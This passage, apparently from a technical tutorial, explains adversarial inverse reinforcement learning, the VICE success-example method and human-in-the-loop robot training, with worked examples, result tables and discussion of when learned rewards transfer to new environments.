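The function f is what the discriminator learns, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is high where the discriminator takes the learner for the expert. Since

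1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

both logarithms contain the same denominator, and it cancels:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, exactly as it would in the maximum entropy model if f were the reward. (In their summary of GAN-GCL, Fu and colleagues print the reward with the opposite sign, which would train the policy to look as unlike the expert as possible. Their algorithm and derivation have it the right way round.)

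A small example shows what the extra structure achieves. Suppose that the expert goes left in some state 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent, and that the learner starts out going left half the time. For simplicity, both reach this state equally often. The best discriminator then gives these values for going left:

| Learner goes left | D | Policy's reward, f − log π | f |
|---|---|---|---|
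| 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.11 |

D falls to 0.5 and the policy's reward fades to zero, as in GAIL. But f stays at log 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and at log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for going right. In general, when D = 0.5, exp(f(s, a)) equals the expert's probability of the action, so f ends as log π_E(a|s).

This logarithm has a meaning in terms of reward. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, with the later entropy bonuses included. In the maximum causal entropy model, the probability of an action is

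π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

and the value V(s) of the state is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a).

The advantage function A measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. In the example, f is 2.2 higher for left than for right, so an expert who goes left nine times out of ten must expect 2.2 points more from doing so.

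Econometricians derive the same formula from a different explanation of why people seem to act at random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes their dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of a certain scale, these models predict the same behaviour as the maximum entropy model. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person chooses partly at random or has hidden reasons, and AIRL infers the same f in both cases.

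The formula also explains why the expert's policy must be stochastic, a requirement in the documentation of a widely available implementation, imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*. If the expert never goes right, log π_E is minus infinity for that action, and no finite f can fit it.

### Why the advantage is a fragile reward

In the training environment, the advantage is a perfectly good reward. Under deterministic dynamics, with a true reward r(s) that depends on the state, it can be written out as

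A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value function as the potential, as in the shaped reward on the six squares. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the agent calculates it from the state it actually reaches. However, f(s, a) takes no next state as input. It stores, for each action, the potential of the state to which that action led during training.

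To see the effect, take an agent in a state S with two actions. Going left leads to L and then to the goal G, and going right leads to a dead end R. The true reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. It belongs to the current state, so the agent collects it on the third step, after two discounts. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the learner has found a reward shaped with Φ(L) = 10 and Φ = 0 in the other states:

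| Step in training | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from S, to L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Right from S, to R | 0 | 0 |
| From L to G | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| In G | 1 | 1 |

Going left returns 9 + 0.9 × (−10) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and going right returns 0. The true reward gives the same returns, so the learned reward appears correct.

Now swap the two actions at S, so that left leads to the dead end and right leads to L, and keep the learned rewards for the actions:

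| Action at S after the swap | Leads to | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Dead end | 0 | 9 |
| Right | L, then the goal | 0.81 | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) + 0.81 × 1 = −8.19 |

An agent trained on the learned reward goes to the dead end. The potential of 10 makes the error large, but using the advantage function as the reward gives the same error on a smaller scale. For an agent that always takes the best action, the values of S, L, G and R are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0, so the advantage at S is 0 for left and −0.81 for right. After the swap, going left to the dead end scores 0 and going right towards the goal scores −0.81. Such a reward simply favours going left, so an agent trained on it does no better than a behavioural clone. Fu and colleagues use a similar three-state example, also with swapped actions.

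### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. To learn such a reward, they keep the discriminator but divide f into two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. In the general version, g can also depend on the action, but the transfer guarantee requires g to depend only on the state.

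Because g depends only on the state, the shaping has to go into h. In the example, f has to be higher for left than for right at S, since the expert prefers left. g(S) is the same for both actions, so the difference has to come from h(s′), which must be higher at L than at R. If training succeeds, g is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, up to a constant, and h gives the value of each state. After the swap, a new agent that trains on g alone correctly assigns 0.81 to the route to the goal and 0 to the dead end.

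The algorithm starts with a set of expert trajectories and an untrained policy, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust g and h so that the discriminator gets better at telling the expert's transitions from the recorded ones.
3. Give each recorded transition the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

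Training produces a policy that imitates the expert and a reward g for use elsewhere. The imitation library trains the policy on the shaped reward and returns the unshaped reward, g, for testing.

### The theorems and their conditions

Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward if several conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, and the dynamics must be deterministic. AIRL must also reach its optimum, where f equals the advantage. In addition, the dynamics must satisfy what Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some common state, and links carry over, so that if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Under these conditions,

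g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V(s) + constant.

The proof sets the two expressions for the advantage equal:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Moving every term that depends on s to one side leaves γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. The side with s doesn't change with the action, so V − h must be the same in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Linked states therefore share the same V − h. If all states are linked, V − h is constant, so g − r is constant too. If h is too high by c everywhere, g is too high by (1 − γ)c.

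A more general theorem covers any IRL method that learns a state-only reward r′(s). Suppose that r′ yields the optimal policy for r in one environment with decomposable dynamics T:

Q_{r′,T}(s, a) = Q_{r,T}(s, a) − k(s), for some function k of the state.

Then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The assumption means that r′ is a shaped version of r, with r′(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s′)] − k(s), where E is the average over next states. Since neither reward depends on the action, the shaping can't either. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the successors of a state must have the same k. The links between states then make k constant, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

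This last argument works for deterministic dynamics. When the dynamics are random, the equation requires only that every action in a state lead to the same average k. Individual successors can still have different values of k, so the conclusion doesn't follow in general. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats AIRL's division into reward and shaping as approximate under stochastic dynamics.

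Decomposability may seem like a technicality, but without it a state-only reward can fail. The four-state example isn't decomposable, because S links L to R but nothing links either of them to G. Consider this learned reward:

| State | S | L | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned reward | −9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Going left returns −9 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and going right returns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the learned reward again fits the expert perfectly. If we add a door that leads straight from S to G, the true return through it is 0.9, the best available. Under the learned reward, the door returns −9 + 0.9 × 1 = −8.1, which is worse than the dead end.

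If the agent could stay in place in every state, the demonstrations would rule out this reward, because an agent that received a reward of 10 per step in L would stay there forever, and the expert doesn't. Staying in place also links each state to its successors. Fu and colleagues mention adding such moves as a way to satisfy the condition in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. The six squares already satisfy it, because a move into a wall leaves the robot in the same square.

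Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward r′(s, a, s′) must depend only on the state if it is disentangled for all dynamics. This is too strong as stated, because potential shaping makes a reward depend on the next state without changing the optimal policies under any dynamics. Their proof gives one action-dependent reward that fails, which doesn't show that every reward that depends on the next state fails.

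The converse does hold for rewards of the form r′(s, a), the form that matters for the single-step discriminator. Under some possible dynamics, every action in a state leads to the same next state. A true reward that depends only on the state then makes all the actions equally good, so r′ must give them all the same reward. This also means h isn't harmful in itself. A new agent could in principle train on the whole of f, as long as g depends only on the state and the agent calculates the shaping from the states it actually reaches.

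The unknown constant is harmless, as Fu and colleagues treat it, if every episode lasts equally long. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the constant can change the best policy. On the six squares, an extra 2 points per move would make entering the goal from the next square worth 12, while walking around forever would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The imitation library stops with an error by default if it detects episodes of different lengths, because the way episodes end leaks information about the reward and can confound the evaluation.

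### Tests of transfer

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 otherwise. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version with a state–action reward learned a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state–action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random. Because the transitions were random, the success of the state-only reward goes somewhat beyond the recovery theorem, which assumes deterministic dynamics.

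Fu and colleagues also ran two harder transfer tests in simulation. In the first, a point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right during the test, so the demonstrated route was blocked. In the second, the demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled two of its front legs.

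In both, the IRL methods learned a reward in the original environment, and a new policy then trained on it in the changed one. GAIL has no reward to pass on, so its policy went into the new environment as it was. The scores are averages over five runs, measured by the true reward:

| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
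| AIRL, state–action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. A plot of the learned reward showed little shaping, so the reward worked wherever the wall stood. The state–action reward rewarded the agent for taking the old route, which now led into the wall, and the agent scored slightly worse than GAIL's unchanged policy.

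The ant result is more mixed. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant, trained with the state-only reward, learned to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl with its two hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The other methods failed to move it forward at all. But it scored only 41 percent of what an ant trained on the true reward did, so the description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" fits the maze much better than the ant.

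Comparing the two versions of AIRL is most informative, because both were retrained in the new environment and differed mainly in whether the reward could depend on the action. The comparison with GAIL is less fair, because its policy was not retrained with the disabled legs. GAN-GCL failed with a state-only reward too, but it had learned poorly in the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

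AIRL may have been helped by using a linear function of the state for g in these tasks. Only h was a neural network with hidden layers, while the discriminators of GAIL and GAN-GCL were two-layer networks throughout. A linear function can reward forward movement but has little room to store the details of a gait. However, the description of the networks suggests that the state–action version used the same linear form. If so, linearity can't be the whole explanation, because that version didn't transfer.

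In all these experiments, Fu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with policies they had trained on the true reward. These policies match the assumed model of behaviour far more closely than a person would, so the results don't show how well AIRL works with human demonstrations.

### Tests of imitation

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on four standard tasks without any change of environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The scores are again averages over five runs:

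| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL, state–action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL with a state–action reward did better than GAIL on two of the four tasks and worse on the other two. Fu and colleagues concluded that learning a reward does not reduce imitation performance, contrary to Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward is an indirect and slow way to obtain a policy. GAN-GCL scored barely better than a random policy on the swimmer task.

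The table also shows that restricting the reward to the state can reduce performance. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running task, the state-only version closed only 67 percent of the gap between the random policy and the expert, while the state–action version slightly exceeded the expert. This is likely because the true reward wasn't state-only, as the standard version of this task penalizes effort, which depends on the action. A user of AIRL therefore has to choose between a reward that can transfer and one that can express everything the expert cares about.

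### Using AIRL in practice

A reward learned in this way can be hard to reuse even when the theory applies, because the discriminator trains against the current policy. Towards the end of training, that policy is already good, and the discriminator may no longer accurately score the poor behaviour of earlier policies. A new agent starts out behaving poorly, so it needs those scores to learn. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. They describe this as only a partial remedy.

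AIRL also needs a lot of training in the environment. The imitation library's example uses 60 expert episodes to train a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, one of the simplest control tasks. A note in the code recommends training for 2 million steps to match the expert.

The version that transfers also requires the state that actually followed each action, because h(s′) is calculated from it. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that this is infeasible in many settings where the learner sees only part of the state or works from recorded data without a faithful simulator. Its method builds on the state–action form instead, and so loses the guarantee of transfer.

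Another limitation is that the demonstrations come from a single environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect demonstrations under several dynamics and choose the next environment where a demonstration would most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

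## Rewards from examples of success: the VICE method

AIRL needs demonstrations with the expert's action at every step, and these are hard to collect for many tasks. Someone who can't steer a robot arm well enough to drape a cloth over a box can still photograph a box with a cloth on it. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, which learns a reward from success examples like this photograph that show the finished task but not how to do it. The AIRL paper has the same first author and also appeared at a conference in 2018, so "Fu et al. (2018)" can mean either paper.

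### Rewards as probabilities

VICE starts from an event, such as "the cup is on the shelf". Let e be 1 if the event happens at a given step and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the logarithm of the event's probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a)

A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Rewards in this form are never positive. This does not limit the designer when all episodes have the same length, because any bounded reward can be made non-positive by subtracting a constant.

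A designer then chooses an event and how often it should happen, which is easier than choosing numerical rewards. Fu and colleagues mention a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, and can earn more by dumping the dirt out and collecting it again. If the event is "the floor is clean", the robot gains nothing by dumping the dirt. It also doesn't need to know for certain whether the event happened, since a probability estimated from its camera images is enough.

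### ALL, AT and ANY

There are three kinds of goal, which the paper calls queries:

- **ALL**: the event should happen at every step, as in balancing on a unicycle or avoiding collisions.
- **AT**: the event should happen at one particular step, such as the end of the episode.
- **ANY**: the event should happen at least once, at whatever step.

In a three-step episode, one robot might hover near the goal, with an event probability of 0.5 at each step. Another might touch the goal at the first step and then move away.

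| Behaviour | Event probabilities | ALL | AT the last step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Touching once | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.955 |

Under ALL, a trajectory's score is the probability that the event happens at all three steps, which is the product of the three probabilities. Under ANY, it is the probability that the event happens at least once, which is 1 minus the probability that it never happens. For touching once, the ANY score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.955. Hovering scores far higher than touching once under ALL and slightly lower under ANY.

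To find the best policy, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the log-probability of meeting the goal from this step onward, and V(s) the same quantity before the agent has chosen an action. With E for the average over next states s′, the equations are:

ALL: Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E[exp(V(s′))] )

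Under ALL, the event must happen now and at every later step, so the log-probabilities add. Under ANY, the event can happen now or, if it doesn't, at a later step. For the robot that touches the goal once, the probability at the last step is 0.05. One step earlier it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and at the first step it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0975 = 0.955, as in the table. AT uses the ALL equation but counts the reward only at the chosen step.

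The paper defines exp(V(s)) as the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, or an integral if the actions are continuous. For the ANY query, it should be the average. With a sum, four actions that each lead to the event with probability 0.5 would give a "probability" of 2. For the ALL query, the error only adds a constant to the reward. It doesn't affect the experiments, which calculate Q along individual trajectories.

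When the dynamics are random, these equations give too much weight to lucky outcomes, as the original maximum entropy model does. Fu and colleagues therefore train policies on a corrected objective, the event's average log-probability over trajectories plus an entropy bonus. Maximizing this objective is not quite the same as maximizing the probability of the event. Suppose half of one policy's trajectories have a 0.9 probability of the event and the other half 0.001. The event happens about 45 percent of the time, but its average log-probability is −3.5. A policy whose trajectories all have a probability of 0.1 averages −2.3, so it scores higher if we ignore the entropy bonus.

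The first experiment used hand-written event probabilities that fell with distance from a target. A simulated robot arm had to throw a block at the target. The block's closest approach averaged 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL, while its average distance was about the same (0.61 with ANY and 0.59 with ALL). This is the expected pattern, though the gap is small for five trials with a spread of about 0.2. On a running task, the paper reports a closest approach of 0.97 for ANY and 2.01 for ALL. But it also reports an average distance of 1.33 for ALL. An average distance can't be smaller than the closest approach in the same runs, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

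### From demonstrations to success examples

Ordinary IRL is the ALL case, in which the event has to happen at every step. The probability that a trajectory meets this goal is the product of exp(r) over its steps, which equals exp(R(τ)), as in the maximum entropy model with deterministic dynamics. IRL in effect assumes that the expert triggers the event at every step, so it needs data from every step. Under AT or ANY, the event has to happen only once, so a single state from that moment can serve as an example.

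VICE learns the event probability with AIRL's discriminator, but trains it to distinguish data recorded from the current policy from success examples instead of expert trajectories. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy, as in AIRL, but the policy is updated to optimize the objective for the chosen query.

The derivation is approximate because it treats the policy's states as if they were drawn evenly from the whole state space, when they come from wherever the policy goes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this mismatch biases the discriminator's negative examples.

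Success examples also do not determine the overall scale of the event probabilities. They show how common each state is among successes, and halving every event probability would leave those proportions unchanged. Under ALL, halving only subtracts log 2 from every reward, but under ANY it can change which behaviour is best. In the three-step example, hovering would then produce the event with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58 and touching once with probability only 0.50, so an agent would choose to hover.

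### How an agent exploits a fixed classifier

A simpler way to use success examples is to train a classifier once, before reinforcement learning starts, and use its output as the reward. The negative examples might come from a robot that moves at random. But reinforcement learning takes the robot to states unlike any in the training data, where the classifier's output can be badly wrong. Because the robot is trained to maximize reward, it tends to find the states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

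Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster. In every success image the arm is next to the coaster, and a randomly moving arm hardly ever gets there. The classifier can therefore separate the success images from images of random movement almost perfectly by the arm's position alone. A robot trained on this classifier could then earn the full reward by moving its arm to the coaster and leaving the mug behind.

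VICE would correct this error during training. Once the robot starts moving its empty arm to the coaster, those images become negative examples, and the discriminator has to use the mug to tell them from the success examples. But nobody checks the recordings, so once the robot begins to succeed, VICE adds its successes as negative examples too.

### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. In the maze, a point had to reach a goal, seen from above in 64 × 64 pixel images. A four-legged ant had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In the pushing task, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal, using camera images and its own joint angles and speeds. Some agents trained instead on the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs,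 so lower is better:

| Task and query | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, ALL | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing, ANY | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant hardly got any closer to the goal under ALL, and under ANY it finished farther away than it started. With VICE, it got most of the way there.

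VICE also did better than the true signal on the ant and pushing tasks. The true signal is 0 until the agent happens to reach the goal, so it gives no guidance at the start. The learned probability rises gradually as the agent approaches, so it acts like a shaping reward. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written shaped reward based on the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder. The true signal worked best in the maze, where the goal is easier to find.

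The choice of query made almost no difference to VICE in these tests. The improvement over the fixed classifier therefore seems to come from retraining on the policy's own states. The ANY query, the paper's more novel idea, has less experimental support.

Fu and colleagues describe success examples as much weaker supervision than the true signal, but 10,000 of them is a lot for a person to provide. The discriminator also needs an action with each example, and a photograph doesn't include one.

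### Asking a person about doubtful successes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted VICE to real robots. Their version needs only images as examples of success, because it samples the missing actions from the current policy. It also reuses old experience instead of discarding it after each update, so training takes tens of thousands of steps rather than the millions the original needed.

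To reduce the number of success examples needed, the robot occasionally shows a person an image and asks whether the task is done. Singh and colleagues chose the image with the highest estimated probability of success among those collected since the last question, because an agent exploits false positives and only images with high scores can be false positives. They found that asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, a common approach in machine learning, worked poorly. An image is added to the success examples if the person says yes, and a no requires no change because VICE already uses all the robot's images as negatives.

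The classifier was also trained on blends of two images, a technique called mixup that makes its output smoother. For example, a blend of 70 percent success image and 30 percent failure image gets the label 0.7. This discourages sudden jumps between 0 and 1, which would leave the robot without guidance.

They tested the method on a real arm whose only input was a camera image of 84 × 84 pixels. Each task had 80 success examples. The success rates come from 10 trials each:

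| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person answered questions about less than half a percent of the robot's steps. Ten trials of a trained policy don't measure how reliably the training works, but simulations with five runs per method support the same conclusion. On a door-opening task, VICE with questions succeeded almost every time, while VICE alone and questions alone each failed in some runs.

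The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of success examples over a single target image. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the examples included books in different slots. The robot usually put the book in the nearest empty slot, whereas a target image would have fixed the slot in advance.

### HIL-SERL

Many later systems go back to training the classifier before reinforcement learning starts, and have people help the robot instead. The best known is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They train a separate classifier for each task on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which an operator collects in about five minutes by steering the robot. The classifier generally gets more than 95 percent of its test images right, and the team collects extra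 examples if they find false positives or false negatives. The robot receives a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in some tasks.

The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck, and does so less and less often as it improves. The robot learns from these corrections by reinforcement learning, so it can become better than the operator. For comparison, the team trained imitation policies on the same number of episodes and corrections. Some of the results, from 100 trials each, were:

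| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL reached 100 percent on every other task as well, and on average its policies worked 1.8 times as fast as the imitation policies.

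Human help makes a large difference to these results, which seem to contradict the failures of fixed classifiers in the earlier papers. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL succeeded in 0 percent of trials on all three tasks the team tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it reached 48 percent on the memory card, 0 percent on the dashboard and 100 percent on flipping an object in a pan. A reward that comes only at the end is useless until the robot succeeds, and people provide the first successes. Their help probably also keeps the robot close to the states in the classifier's training data, where the classifier makes fewer errors for it to exploit, although the team didn't test this.

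The approach is still in use. According to its appendix, *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly tasks, trains one classifier per task and gives a reward of 1 when that classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

### False positives during training

A classifier with 95 percent accuracy can still reward many failed episodes, because it judges every step and a single false positive can end an episode with a reward. Suppose that it labels 1 percent of the frames in which the task is unfinished as successes, and that these errors are independent. Then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of failed episodes with 100 steps would earn a reward. This applies the ANY calculation to errors. Real errors tend to come in clusters, which lowers the figure, but training also steers the robot toward them.

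A success test can even report success more often for failed attempts than for successful ones. Robometer, the video model from *CriticHack*'s drawer experiments, also has a success test. Luo and colleagues found that it reported success in 89 percent of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73 percent of those that opened the right one.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, warn that a classifier with up to 95 percent precision before the robot starts learning can still produce many false positives and false negatives during learning. In their system, SiLRI, an operator corrects wrong labels with a foot pedal, and the classifier then retrains on the corrected data. This resembles the label queries in Singh and colleagues' method, except that the operator has to notice the error.

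SiLRI trained for 40 to 65 minutes per task. In 15 trials of each task, it succeeded every time at closing a bin and at hanging a decorative knot on a hook, and 67 percent of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place. HIL-SERL, trained for just as long, succeeded in 93, 0 and 27 percent of trials, respectively. These tasks allowed much more movement than the ones in the HIL-SERL paper, and Zhao and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's failure on the knot to the larger space the robot had to explore. They also changed how the robot learns from corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corrected classifier contributed.

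A fixed classifier can become no better than guessing when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to push candy and to put away a medicine box while the scene changed several times. An operator confirmed successes as they happened. The fixed classifier's agreement with the operator fell to about 46 percent on the first task and 40 percent on the second, where guessing would give 50 percent. A classifier that kept learning from the confirmations finished at about 96 and 91 percent.

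Zhang and colleagues' system never uses the classifier's output as a positive label, so a false positive can't reinforce itself. Every frame without a confirmation counts as a negative, including successes that the operator missed. The agreement figures use these labels, so they don't measure how often the classifier was right about the task. The robot's success rate is better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 percent of trials with the candy and 73 percent with the medicine box, compared with 70 and 47 percent when the classifier was left fixed.

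## When a learned reward carries over to a new environment

A fixed success classifier can fail in a new scene because its training images didn't cover that scene. A learned reward can also fail in a new environment because several rewards can explain the same behaviour perfectly in the training environment but imply different behaviour elsewhere. More data from the training environment can't solve this problem, which is called partial identifiability. To study it separately from other errors, theorists assume unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of the demonstrator's behaviour.

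### Which rewards remain possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under the three most common behavioural models. In the simplest, the person acts optimally. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

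Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The maximum causal entropy model has the same form, but its Q also includes the entropy bonuses from later steps, so the person accounts for their later choices being noisy too.

In both noisy models, the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their Q-values:

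log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

Behaviour determines the differences in value between actions in a state, but not the overall value V(s) of that state. An observer can pick any V and still find a reward that fits the behaviour, because the average reward for an action is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where E is the average over next states. Picking a different V amounts to potential shaping.

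This formula contains only the average reward, so one can also raise the reward for one possible result of an action and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, which also allows any reward for a transition that never happens. They proved that shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity under both noisy models, if β or its equivalent is known.

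The remaining set is large. The six squares give six states, and there are four actions, so a reward that can depend on the state, the action and the next state consists of 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 numbers. Noisy behaviour fixes only 6 × 3 = 18 combinations of them. Most of the 144 numbers are rewards for moves that are impossible on this floor, so they have no effect until the dynamics change.

Optimal behaviour leaves even more rewards possible. An observer can again choose any value for each state, and any reward then fits if the optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it, by any amount. If a commuter always takes the train, the bus could be almost as good or far worse. If the commuter instead takes the train on 70 percent of days, takes the bus on 20 percent and walks on 10 percent, a noisy model with β = 1 puts the train log(70/20) = 1.25 points above the bus and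 the bus log(20/10) = 0.69 points above walking.

### What the ambiguity does in the training environment

In the training environment, this ambiguity does little harm. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Any reward that fits a noisy expert's behavior therefore ranks every policy correctly, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

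A reward that fits an optimal expert has the right optimal policies, but it usually ranks some suboptimal policies in the wrong order. This matters when training stops short of the optimum, because the agent then ends up with a suboptimal policy. The optimal policies are only guaranteed to be right if the expert shows every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes the same one, the data fit both a reward that values the routes equally and one that favors the route taken.

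All three models assume exponential discounting, with the same factor γ at every step. Many behavioural scientists think that hyperbolic discounting, which puts extra weight on the immediate future, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) found that IRL generally can't identify even the correct optimal policy for agents that use hyperbolic or other non-exponential discounting.

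### Why transfer has no guarantee

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem of transfer with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work in the same way, and the grid wraps around at the edges. The following numbers for two rewards reproduce their example:

| Step the robot actually makes | Reward A | Reward B |
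|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1 under A and (−3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 1 under B. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, going right earns 3 under A and −3 under B, so an agent trained on B does the opposite of an agent trained on A.

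The general theorem is much stronger than the example. It covers any change in the dynamics, however small, even in a single state. Whatever the expert did, some of the rewards that fit that behavior differ from each other as much as two rewards can in the new environment.

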